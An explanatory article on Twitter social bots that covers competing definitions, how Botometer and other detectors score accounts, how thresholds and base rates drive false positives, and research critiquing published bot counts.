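# Social bots on Twitter: how common they are, what they post about politics and epidemics, and whether they influence people

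## What is a social bot?

A social bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and that posts or interacts with other accounts much as a person would. Some send out earthquake warnings or news headlines, while others pose as ordinary citizens and promote a candidate, a product or a rumour. Researchers have studied bots on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) far more than on any other platform. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the fact that outsiders could collect Twitter posts in bulk for free until 2023.

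### How software runs an account

Twitter opened in 2006. Its users write short public posts (tweets), which appear in the feeds of the accounts that follow them. Readers can like a post, reply to it, or repost (retweet) it to their own followers. A hashtag, a word with the # sign in front, groups posts on one subject, and the platform lists "trending" words and hashtags that have suddenly become popular. The numbers of followers, likes and reposts are public, and people take them as signs of popularity, which creates a reason to fake them.

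Programs can do most of this too, through the API (application programming interface), which lets software read from the platform and post to it. Twitter kept its API open and encouraged developers to experiment. In *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) attribute the large number of automated accounts on Twitter to that choice.

In *Social Bots*, Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017) built a simple bot to show how little work it takes. One part, the listener, registered with Twitter for a set of hashtags or topics, and Twitter then sent it a share of the matching posts as they appeared. Each post triggered the other part, which replied through the API. The framework took about 30 lines of code, which a moderately experienced programmer could write in less than an hour. This bot only greeted people, but the same framework could return the weather forecast for a city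 named in the post, or answer everyone with a fixed political slogan.

The first bot was easy to tell from a person because it answered instantly, was active around the clock and could not follow a conversation. Grimme and colleagues then designed a more human-like version and tested 30 such bots on Twitter. These bots paused at night, posted at a human rate, varied their timing, and followed other accounts to gain followers in return. Software still could not hold a believable conversation in 2017, so the researchers suggested that a person write the text while the software handled the routine activity. Language models have since made the writing easier to automate.

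An operator can also bypass the API by using a program that simulates a person's clicks on the ordinary website. Under X's *Automation rules* (April 2026 version), this can lead to permanent suspension. X allows software to post outside information such as weather data, repost for information or entertainment, and reply to people who have asked for a reply. It forbids automated likes, bulk following, near-identical posts from several accounts, and any automation meant to push a topic up the trending list. Operators need X's written approval for bots that write replies with AI. An operator with something to hide has little reason to follow these rules.

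### Cyborgs, trolls, fake followers and labelled bots

The word "bot" has had many meanings. In the 1990s it covered almost any program that acted by itself online. In computer security, a "botnet" is a network of hijacked computers, but in research on Twitter it is a group of bot accounts under one operator. Gorwa and Guilbeault warn about the claim, often found at the start of articles on bots, that bots make up more than half of web traffic. Those bots are mostly programs that index and copy web pages for search engines and similar services, and they don't run social media accounts.

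A cyborg is an account that a person and a program run together. Gorwa and Guilbeault quote a 2010 definition, "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", which doesn't specify how much assistance is enough. Before the 2017 general election in Britain, for instance, some people volunteered their real profiles for automated political posting. Cyborgs are also hard to detect automatically, because a little human activity obscures the patterns that detection tools use.

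A troll is a person who posts under a false or provocative identity, sometimes for pay. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2020), a bulletin from a NATO-affiliated research centre, likewise distinguishes bots, which are automated accounts, from trolls, which are coordinated, anonymous accounts run by people. Newspapers often ignore this distinction. British and American coverage of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that paid people to post under invented names, used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably, and Gorwa and Guilbeault note that some Polish speakers do the same with the two words.

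Fake followers are accounts that exist to make somebody look popular. Customers buy them in batches, along with likes and views. NATO StratCom COE (2020) bought 337,768 fake engagements on several platforms as a test, and more than 98 per cent were still in place four weeks later. Nearly all of the engagements were views, but more than 80 per cent of the 14,566 others also remained. A fake follower only has to follow the customer, so it may never post. A study that collects tweets about an election will miss accounts that never post, while a study of a politician's follower list may find thousands of them.

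Some bots are openly automated. Engadget's *Twitter's new rules require labels for 'high-quality' bots* (2020) gives two examples: @earthquakeSF, which posted whenever the San Francisco Bay Area had an earthquake, and @tinycarebot, which reminded people to drink water. Twitter later added an "automated" label for such accounts. According to X's *About automated account labels*, the label also links to the human-run account of the bot's manager. X's *Developer Agreement* requires the label, but the operator has to switch it on, so an account without one may still be automated.

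### Broad and narrow definitions

Researchers do not agree on which of these accounts are social bots. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) provides the most quoted definition, in which a social bot is a computer algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Much of the later disagreement is about which of the definition's three parts (automation, imitation and influence) to keep.

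Narrow definitions require a social bot to imitate humans, try to influence them, or both. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017) reviewed 103 papers in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* and concluded that a bot is "social" only if it closely imitates a human. They treated intent separately, so a helpful bot can be social, while a spam bot that posts identical adverts is not. Grimme and colleagues cite two researchers who also include a bot's purpose in the definition. Samuel Woolley describes social bots as mimicking human users and manipulating public opinion, and Simon Hegelich describes them as hidden actors with a political agenda.

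The broad definition requires only automation. Cresci and colleagues count any account that is "totally or partially automated". Twitter said in *bot or not* (2020) that a bot is "an automated account — nothing more or less". Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected 18 academic definitions from 2016 to 2024, along with several from industry and government, and found automation in all of them. They define a bot as an automated account that may create, distribute or collect content, and form or dissolve relationships. Grimme and colleagues give the broadest of these definitions, which covers any automated agent that communicates with people online, including Apple's voice assistant Siri.

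Researchers disagree about the definition partly because they come from different disciplines. *Exploring social bots* (2024) reports that computer scientists give more weight to technical features, and social scientists to social consequences. There are also arguments for each definition. Ng and Carley defend the broad one by arguing that the same software serves good and bad ends and behaves alike in both. Cresci and colleagues add that automation is an objective property, whereas researchers will differ in their judgements about purpose. The argument for the narrow definition is that the public is worried about deception, which can't be measured by a count that mixes earthquake alerts with political impostors.

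Four ordinary cases show how much depends on the choice.

| Case | Broad definition: any full or partial automation | Narrow definition: automation that poses as a person to steer opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A news agency's automatic headline feed | Bot | Not a bot |
| A person who schedules posts in advance | Bot, or more exactly a cyborg | Not a bot |
| A paid employee with ten false identities | Not a bot | Not a bot |
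| A hidden network that reposts one side's messages | Bots | Bots |

Researchers disagree about how to classify automated headline feeds. Ferrara and colleagues list simple news feeds among the harmless social bots, although a feed doesn't emulate a person and so hardly fits their own definition. Stieglitz and colleagues exclude news bots from the "social" group. Cresci and colleagues describe a critical test of a detection tool in which the testers labelled newswire accounts as human. If a tool meant to find any automation flags such a feed, it is correct under the broad definition, but the testers' labels would make the result a false positive (a human account wrongly labelled as a bot).

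Accounts that schedule their posts are hard to classify because they are only partly automated. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether someone who schedules tweets in Tweetdeck, a widely used tool that Twitter bought in 2011, is already a cyborg, and they find no agreed threshold. Taken literally, the broad definition would count many press officers and small businesses as bots. Cresci and colleagues would prefer that researchers score accounts by how automated they are rather than classify each one as a bot or a human.

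Neither definition covers the paid employee, though many people have this kind of deception in mind when they complain about bots. If the employee loads one message into a tool that posts it from all ten accounts, the accounts become partly automated and both definitions cover them. X avoids this problem by forbidding the use of a fake identity in a way that disrupts other people's experience, whether or not the account is automated.

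Only the hidden reposting network counts as bots under both definitions, and the strictest versions might exclude even some of these networks. Hegelich's would exclude a network that advertises trainers, because it has no political agenda. Under Stieglitz and colleagues' definition, the answer would depend largely on how human the accounts look, and an account with no picture, no biography and only reposts does not look very human.

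The broad definition of a social bot is safer to use when reading the research, because researchers can look for signs of automation in a few million tweets but can seldom tell who is behind an account or what they want. A high bot count therefore does not by itself show that many accounts are trying to deceive people.

### Activity, exposure and effect

Early concern about bots centred on spam. By 2010 computer scientists had noticed that Twitter's openness suited people who spread adverts and malicious links, and in 2011 a team at Texas A&M University caught thousands of bots by setting up accounts that tweeted gibberish and seeing who followed them. Ferrara and colleagues also describe bots that supported candidates and smeared opponents before the 2010 US midterm elections, posting thousands of tweets that linked to fake news sites. Researchers reported heavy bot activity around the 2016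 Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump that year, and Congress called in Facebook and Twitter to testify about foreign manipulation. During the pandemic attention turned to bots that pushed anti-vaccine messages. According to Ng and Carley, Elon Musk declared in 2022 that at least 20 per cent of Twitter's users were bots.

Much of this concern rested on counts of bots and their posts, which measure activity. These counts do not measure exposure (how often people see the posts) or effect (whether the posts change what people believe, say or do).

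Suppose 500 hidden bots each post 100 times about a referendum. If a researcher collects 250,000 tweets on the subject, including all 50,000 from the bots, the bot share is 20 per cent. If the bots have no followers except one another, almost no voters may see their posts. If a celebrity reposts one of them, a million people may see it, though most may already agree with it or scroll past. The bot share is practically the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many people the bots reached or influenced.

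The three also need different evidence. To measure activity, a researcher needs a collection of posts and a way to identify the bots. Measuring exposure requires records of what the platform displayed, and for most of the period scholars have studied, only Twitter had these. In a 2021 interview that Twitter published, its head of site integrity, Yoel Roth, said the company judged the influence of bots by impressions, the number of people who see a tweet. He added that it often left spam in place but kept it out of searches, trends and the feeds of people who did not follow the account. A tweet that a researcher collected through the API might therefore have reached almost no one. Twitter used this argument to dismiss outside studies of bots. The logic is sound, though the argument was convenient for Twitter, which held the viewing data. View counts, where they exist, may also be inflated.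 Gorwa and Guilbeault report that when one researcher calculated that Facebook users had seen posts from Russian-linked pages more than a hundred million times, others answered that automated accounts could have produced some of those views.

The effect of bots on people is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who did not. Someone who reposts a bot's message has seen it and acted on it, but might have posted much the same thing anyway. Cresci and colleagues write that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on detecting bots and describing their behaviour, and have left their impact largely unexplored.

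Bots may also influence people who never read bots' posts. Ferrara and colleagues were most concerned with false popularity, the impression that many people endorse a claim when few do. If bots add 5,000 likes to a real person's tweet, or push a hashtag onto the trending list, readers see content written by humans, but bots have inflated its apparent popularity.

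## How do researchers decide that an account is a bot?

Researchers outside Twitter cannot see what controls an account, so they infer automation from public information: the account's profile, its posts and their timing, and the other accounts it interacts with. They have used Botometer more than any other tool. Indiana University opened it to the public in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Botometer rates how closely an account resembles known bots, and the researcher decides how high the rating must be to count the account as a bot.

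### How Botometer works

Botometer's developers trained it on accounts already labeled "bot" or "human", and the software looked for patterns that separate the two groups. The first version used about 15,000 bots, which the Texas A&M team had caught with its gibberish-tweeting accounts, and about 16,000 human accounts. In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, who helped develop the tool, acknowledge that nobody has a definitive record of which accounts are bots. Some of the labels may therefore be wrong, and those errors can cause Botometer to misclassify other accounts.

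To rate a new account, Botometer collects its 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mention it. It turns these and the profile into more than 1,000 numbers, called features. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, sort the features into six families:

- **Profile:** the account's age, the length of its name, whether it still has the default picture.
- **Friends:** the age, language and popularity of the accounts it reposts or mentions, and of those that repost or mention it.
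- **Network:** the shape of the web of reposts, mentions and hashtags around it.
- **Timing:** the gaps between one tweet, repost or mention and the next.
- **Content and language:** the number and variety of words, and the proportions of nouns, verbs and adjectives.
- **Sentiment:** how happy or agitated the words are, and which emoticons appear.

One property can yield many features. For example, Botometer records eight statistics about the gaps between tweets, including the shortest, the longest and the average. A script that posts every ten minutes and a person who posts in bursts can have the same average gap, but their shortest and longest gaps will differ.

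The features go into a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (does the account repost more than it writes? is it less than a year old?) that ends in "bot" or "human". The software builds each tree from a different random selection of accounts and features, so the trees make different mistakes. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. The share of trees that end in "bot" is the account's raw bot score, from 0 to 1.

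Many users wrongly read a score of 0.3 as a 30 per cent chance that the account was a bot. According to Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, an explanation on the website did not end the confusion. In 2018 the developers therefore added a formula that shifts the raw scores so that about 60 per cent of the training accounts with a calibrated score of 0.6 are bots. The website shows this score on a scale from 0 to 5.

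That still isn't the chance that a given Twitter account is a bot, because about half of the training accounts were bots and the share on Twitter is much lower. The developers added a second figure, the "complete automation probability", which corrects for this with Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

Here P(bot) is the share of all accounts that are bots. Botometer uses a value of 15 per cent, the top of the 9–15 per cent range that Varol and colleagues estimated with an earlier version of the tool.

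### From an account to a label

PorchLight47 is an invented Twitter account. In 2019, it is 14 months old, follows 2,100 accounts and has 190 followers. Of its last 200 tweets, 184 are reposts, most made less than a minute after the previous one, and nearly all are about the same senator. It never posts between 1 and 6 a.m. This record could come from a script or from a retired person who goes through the political news over breakfast and dinner.

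Botometer converts the account's record into features, such as the share of its posts that are reposts (0.92) and the number of accounts it follows for each follower it has (11). If 62 of the 100 decision trees classify the account as a bot, its raw score is 0.62, which calibration lowers to 0.60. The website shows this as 3 out of 5.

PorchLight47 scores about 0.60, but its complete automation probability, the chance that an account with that score is a bot, is far lower. Botometer assumes that 150 of every 1,000 Twitter accounts are bots and 850 are people. If 6 per cent of the bots and 4 per cent of the people score about 0.60, then nine bots and 34 people have that score. The chance that PorchLight47 is a bot is therefore 9 in 43, or 21 per cent.

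Whether PorchLight47 counts as a bot depends on the threshold the researcher sets. A researcher would classify it as a bot with a threshold of 0.43 or 0.5, but as a human with a threshold of 0.76.

Published thresholds vary widely. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer found that 0.5 was the most common, with 0.7 and 0.8 also in use. For *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018), Pew Research Center checked the scores against 206 accounts that people had classified, and a threshold near 0.43 gave the most accurate labels. *Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (2019) used its own labelled accounts to set a threshold of 0.47. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a study of partisan bots, used 0.3 on the grounds that this matched 0.5 in versions before the 2018 calibration. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the version.

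The choice of threshold can reverse a result. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer collected tweets about two cryptocurrencies, Shiba Inu and Floki, and about Apple shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, the share from likely bots was highest for Apple. Many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

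*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) makes the more basic objection that researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold and find many. This is a serious problem for counts of bots, because the right threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the count is supposed to measure. It matters less when a study compares two groups of accounts. Botometer's developers recommend making such comparisons by looking at the whole spread of scores or repeating the analysis with several thresholds.

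### What changed between versions

Scores from different versions are usually not comparable, so the date of a study matters.

| Version | Introduced | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (BotOrNot) | May 2014 | 1,150 features; trained on the Texas A&M bots and a set of human accounts |
| V2 | May 2016 | Added accounts that volunteers had labelled by hand |
| V3 | May 2018 | 1,209 features; added purchased fake followers, newer spam bots and celebrities; calibrated scores and complete automation probability |
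| V4 | September 2020 | Separate forests for different types of bot; BotometerLite for large datasets |
| Botometer X | 2024 | Archived scores only |

V4 was the largest change to the method. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) found that human accounts look much alike from one dataset to the next, but each type of bot has its own distinguishing features. Spam bots use many adjectives because they advertise products, and fake followers follow far more accounts than they have followers. A random forest trained on one type of bot tended to give low bot scores to the other types.

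V4 keeps a general forest, adds one for each type of bot, and uses the result from whichever forest is most confident. Suppose the general forest scores an account at 0.3, which counts as 0.7 in favour of "human", and the fake-follower forest scores it at 0.9. The account gets a high bot score because the fake-follower forest is more confident. On datasets kept out of training, the tool found 84 per cent of bots on average, up from 42 per cent.

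V4 also redefined the complete automation probability, which is now the probability that an account with a given score or higher is automated, according to the developers' announcement, CNetS's *Botometer V4* (2020). In an example from Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, a raw score of 0.96 corresponds to a probability of 90 per cent. Even at that high threshold, one in ten of the accounts above it would be human.

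Botometer V4 was also slow, since Twitter's limits allowed it to check at most 43,200 accounts a day with one access key. BotometerLite could check 8.6 million because it uses only an account's profile. It also works on old collections of tweets, because each tweet came with a copy of its author's profile at the time. But it ignores what the account writes and which accounts it interacts with.

### Rules, BotHunter and network-based classifiers

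A simple activity rule might count every account that posts more than 50 times a day as a bot. Such a rule is easy to understand and check. It catches crude spammers, but it also mislabels some very active people and misses silent fake followers and bots that post at a human rate. In *Automation on Twitter*, Beatson, Gibson and colleagues built one detection method from a fixed list of commonly cited signs and another that was more flexible. They concluded that ordinary users can't be expected to recognise bots with certainty.

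A name that ends in a long string of digits is a popular but weak sign of a bot, because Twitter generates such names itself. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, found them on 8.8 per cent of accounts in a large sample of active users.

BotHunter, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a random forest like Botometer but needs much less data. *BotSSCL* (2024) lists its inputs as profile data and a few figures derived from them, such as tweets per day and the randomness of the user name. BotHunter's developers, Beskow and Carley, set out the approach in *Its All in a Name* (2018), which proposed a "tool-box" of models for different amounts of data. To get training examples, they searched Twitter for accounts whose names were random strings of characters. This suits mass-produced accounts, but a profile-based model has little evidence for identifying a bot with a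 plausible name and profile. In *You Are Known by Your Friends*, they also tested models that examine an account's network.

Network-based classifiers combine an account's own features with those of the accounts it follows or is followed by. An account that looks ordinary on its own may stand out because of these connections.

*TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 detectors on a dataset of one million accounts and the links between them. The most accurate detector, a network-based classifier called BotRGCN, matched the dataset's labels for 79.7 per cent of the test accounts. BotHunter matched them for 72.8 per cent and Botometer for 49.9 per cent. When the researchers removed BotRGCN's network component, its accuracy fell to 75.4 per cent.

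There are reasons to be cautious about this ranking. Botometer was a ready-made service, while most of the other detectors had been trained on part of the dataset used for the ranking. Software also produced most of the labels, because experts examined only 1,000 accounts and the team labelled the rest by combining eight hand-written rules with seven trained models. Three of those models were network-based, including one of the type used in BotRGCN, and this may have favoured that detector. The final labels matched the experts' verdicts for 90.5 per cent of the accounts set aside for checking.

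Accuracy is also a crude measure here. Because 86 per cent of the accounts in the dataset are labelled human, a program that called every account human would score 86 per cent. BotRGCN scored only 57.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) with recall (the share of bots that the detector flags).

### Groups that act in step

Botometer and BotHunter evaluate one account at a time, so they can miss a botnet whose members each look normal. Other methods compare accounts with one another and need no labelled examples. Yang and colleagues describe a program called DeBot, which looks for accounts that tweet at the same moments. Another method writes each account's history as a string of letters, for instance T for a tweet, R for a repost and P for a reply. Two people are unlikely to share a long run such as TRRPRRTRRPRR, so accounts that do may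 be running the same script.

Comparing every pair of accounts takes a lot of computation, since a million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. Each method also finds only the behaviour it is designed to detect. Cresci and colleagues note that a detector of synchronised reposting would probably be useless against bots that only follow people. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* that coordination does not prove automation. For example, campaign volunteers who all repost a message at an agreed time would look much like a botnet.

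### Human judgement and takedown lists

People can notice things that no one thought to program, such as a stolen photograph or replies that make no sense, and researchers often use their judgments to test software. However, these judgments are less reliable than that use suggests. For V2, Varol and colleagues had 3,000 accounts inspected with the help of four volunteers, who saw examples but had no precise rules. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75 per cent of the accounts they both judged. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They took around 35 seconds per account. At that pace, one person would need about 9,700 hours to inspect a million accounts.

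Researchers can take labels from lists of accounts that Twitter removed. In 2018 Twitter began publishing data on accounts that it had taken down and attributed to state-linked campaigns. It could identify these accounts using evidence that outsiders never see, such as login records. But Twitter chose the accounts by who was behind them, so the lists mix bots with trolls, and they omit every campaign that Twitter missed. A detector trained on them may learn to recognise one government's propaganda rather than automation.

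Ordinary suspensions are even harder to interpret, because Twitter also suspended people for abuse and other offences. Elmas found that accounts that several people had checked on Botometer had higher bot scores and were more likely to be suspended later. This suggests that users' suspicions, bot scores and suspensions partly reflect the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that the suspended accounts were bots.

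### Botometer after 2023

Botometer could not work without fresh data from Twitter, which ended free API access in 2023. Public checks of accounts had reached a monthly record of 79,621 in January, according to Elmas. They fell to about 520 a day by June and had stopped by early July.

The tool returned in 2024 as Botometer X. It is an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API* (2024), the instructions from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Accounts opened after May 2023 therefore have no archived score. The scores come from BotometerLite, which uses only profiles and dates from 2020, before bots could write with tools such as ChatGPT. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* catalogue entry notes that researchers who have their own data can still get new scores.

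## How often are accounts wrongly labelled as bots?

A detection tool can mistakenly label a person as a bot (a false positive) or a bot as a person. How often it makes each mistake depends on the accounts, the version of the tool and the threshold, so no single error rate applies to all research on bots. Most of the evidence concerns Botometer. Critics have tested it on accounts they already knew to be bots or people, and have checked by hand some of the accounts it flagged in published studies.

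### Known bots and known people

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer V3 scores for 4,134 accounts from March to June 2019. About half were easy to classify because they belonged to members of the German parliament and the US Congress or were openly labelled bots, many of them from Botwiki, a website that collects creative bots. Varol and colleagues had labelled the other half by hand and used them to train Botometer.

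Developers often measure a detector by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. Botometer's developers had reported 0.94. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured 0.85 across all their accounts. They got 0.93 when they compared the openly labelled bots with US politicians, but only 0.77 when they compared them with German politicians.

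This measure does not account for how rare bots are. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their accounts so that 15 per cent were bots, Botometer's assumed share for Twitter, and applied a threshold of 0.76. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2, meaning that 41 per cent of the accounts labelled as bots were people and Botometer missed 80 per cent of the bots. When the German politicians were the only humans in the sample, precision fell to 0.24 and recall to 0.1, so about three in four of the flagged accounts belonged to politicians.

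Botometer's developers had suggested that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts to some degree. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above the threshold and found one who had, a woman whose Facebook posts also went out automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts and had posted nothing during the three months.

Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27.2 per cent of the openly labelled bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another, compared with 7.4 per cent of the German politicians and 0.6 per cent of the American ones. A researcher who scores the same accounts a week apart may therefore get two different lists of bots.

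These error rates are specific to the accounts tested. Botometer may score a bot that posts computer-generated art under its own name quite differently from one that poses as a voter. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected disguised bots to be harder to find, but they didn't test any.

### Why errors matter more when bots are rare

Suppose a researcher scores 100,000 accounts, of which 15,000 are bots. With a recall of 0.2, Botometer finds 3,000 of the bots and misses 12,000. With a precision of 0.59, it also wrongly flags about 2,100 people as bots. The false positive rate, which is the share of the 85,000 people who are wrongly flagged, is only 2.5 per cent.

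If only 1 per cent of the accounts are bots and the error rates stay the same, Botometer correctly flags 200 bots and wrongly flags about 2,400 people.

| In 100,000 accounts | 15% bots | 1% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots labelled as bots | 3,000 | 200 |
| People labelled as bots | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Bots missed | 12,000 | 800 |
| Precision | 59% | 8% |
| Bot share the researcher would report | 5.1% | 2.6% |

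Botometer tells bots from people just as well in the second case, but its precision falls to about 8 per cent because there are many more people to mislabel and few bots to find.

A raw count can also be too low or too high. In the first case the researcher reports a third of the true bot share, and in the second more than twice the true share. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out and the total is right when about 3 per cent of accounts are bots, but four in five of the accounts labelled as bots would still be people. This matters for any study that goes on to describe what "the bots" posted.

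### How to correct a count

A researcher who knows the error rates can work backwards from the observed bot share to the true one. The accounts above the threshold are a mixture of correctly labelled bots and mislabelled people:

observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

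In the first example, this gives (5.1 − 2.5) / (20 − 2.5), or about 15 per cent, which is correct. Epidemiologists have used the same formula since 1978 to correct for errors in medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3 per cent of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate was 2.4 per cent. It was very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the false positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

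The formula works only if the error rates fit the accounts under study. Suppose the researcher in the first example took the rates from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test on German politicians, where recall was 10 per cent and the false positive rate works out at 5.6 per cent. The corrected bot share would be minus 11 per cent, which is impossible, so the mistake would be obvious. If the researcher used the right recall but a false positive rate of 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5, the corrected share would be about 10 per cent, which looks plausible but is a third too low.

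Wu and Resnick (2024) explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that such corrections assume bots and people each score the same way in the new data as in the labelled sample. Small changes in the observed share then become large changes in the estimate. In the example above, one percentage point becomes nearly six. Another method assumes that accounts with a given score are always equally likely to be bots, which makes real changes look smaller than they are. If many more bots join a discussion before an election, for instance, an account that scores 0.6 is more likely to be a bot than it was before. The choice between the two assumptions matters less when the detector is more accurate.

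Researchers can estimate error rates most safely by hand-checking a sample of their own data. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend checking every flagged account, or a random sample if that isn't possible, with separate samples for accounts that differ in language or topic. They also recommend checking accounts that the tool labelled as human, because checking only flagged accounts measures precision but not recall.

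### Inspecting the accounts that Botometer flagged

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil reject Botometer counts altogether. They argue first that the counts are circular, because the right threshold for labelling an account a bot depends on the share of bots, which is what the count is meant to measure. Suppose a pattern of activity is four times as common among bots as among people. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with this pattern has an 80 per cent chance of being a bot. If 15 per cent are bots, the chance is 41 per cent, so the account is more likely to be a person.

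This objection is sound for raw counts, but it doesn't apply to counts corrected with measured error rates, because the correction works with any fixed threshold and without a guess about the number of bots. Researchers do have to check accounts by hand to measure those error rates, and many of these studies left that step out.

Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on accounts known to be human or automated. In April 2018, using a threshold of 0.5, it classified 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure had dropped to 0.4 per cent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. In other tests that month, Botometer labelled 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 35.9 per cent of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots, and 60.7 per cent of the bots from Botwiki as human.

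Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger reported that the share of bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the study in May 2019. They used Botometer to score 521,991 followers of the same parties, with the same threshold of 0.76, and 51.8 per cent were labelled bots. Botometer had moved from V2 to V3 since the election, which may explain part of the increase, but it is hard to believe that the true share had risen fivefold.

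Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and inspected every 2,500th one, 109 in all. They read the tweets and conversations, looked for unusual timing, and checked which apps had sent the posts. They found no bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had posted only one tweet, and Gallwitz and Kreil confirmed that a new account gets a score close to the maximum after its first tweet. One of the single-tweet accounts belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Long inactivity seemed to be another common cause of high scores.

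They conclude that the best estimate of the number of bots among the parties' followers is zero, which goes too far. If 2 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots (about 5,400 accounts), a sample of 109 would still contain no bots about one time in nine. They also did not inspect any accounts below the threshold. An account with a single tweet gives an inspector little evidence, and some of these accounts could have been bought as fake followers. Even so, most of the 51.8 per cent must have been wrongly flagged.

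Follower lists are a hard test for Botometer because they contain many inactive accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil also wanted to check accounts that other researchers had counted as bots, but only one team, led by Adam Dunn, gave them its list. Dunn's team had collected about five million accounts that tweeted about vaccines between 2017 and 2019, and Botometer had flagged 197,971 of them at a threshold of 0.5. Of the 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could inspect, 116 showed no sign of automation. They included the Canadian Academy of the History of Pharmacy, paediatricians, a trauma surgeon and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had reposted an appeal containing the word "vaccinations", which sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

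The other five were automated to some degree but harmless. One posted research jobs in the Netherlands and another reposted anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy. Eleven more accounts in the sample no longer existed, so nobody could inspect them. If all 11 had been bots, precision would still have been only 12 per cent.

Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams that checked Botometer's labels in their own data, with similar results.

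| Flagged accounts | Inspected by hand | Judged automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweeters on the list from Dunn's team | 121 | 5 |
| Users in the debate about masks | 29 | 0 |
| Users in a study of opinions on vaccines | 68 | 1 |

Only six of these 327 accounts were automated. The four collections don't represent Twitter as a whole, and three of them concern health, but they come from the kind of research that people used Botometer for.

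### What detectors learn from labelled accounts

Detectors can make many mistakes on new accounts even though their accuracy often exceeds 95 per cent in their developers' tests. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) looked for the explanation in the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and compare detectors. They replaced complex models with decision trees that classify each account using at most four yes-or-no questions.

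In one of the most widely used datasets, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98 per cent of the accounts correctly. A neural network had achieved almost perfect results on the same data. The check works because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account wrote to people who had tweeted about an earthquake. It is useless for recognising bots elsewhere because it depends on how these people were found.

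Other datasets had similar quirks. In TwiBot-20, a predecessor of TwiBot-22, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account was 82 per cent accurate, five points below the best model. The dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In the Texas A&M collection, the source of Botometer's first bots, two questions were enough to classify 91 per cent of accounts correctly. The date an account was opened was a useful clue, because the team had caught mostly new spam accounts over about eight months.

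If the simple questions had captured a real difference between bots and people, they would also work on other datasets. Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. For seven of the ten datasets, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on bots and on people) was between 52 and 62 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The other three results, from 77 to 84 per cent, involved datasets that shared accounts with the others or were collected in similar ways.

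Botometer V4 was designed to solve this problem by using a separate random forest for each type of bot, but Hays and colleagues found that even spam bots differ greatly from one dataset to the next. A small decision tree could usually identify which of seven collections a spam bot came from, using clues such as one group's tweeting in Italian. A forest trained on these collections may therefore fail on spam bots from other sources.

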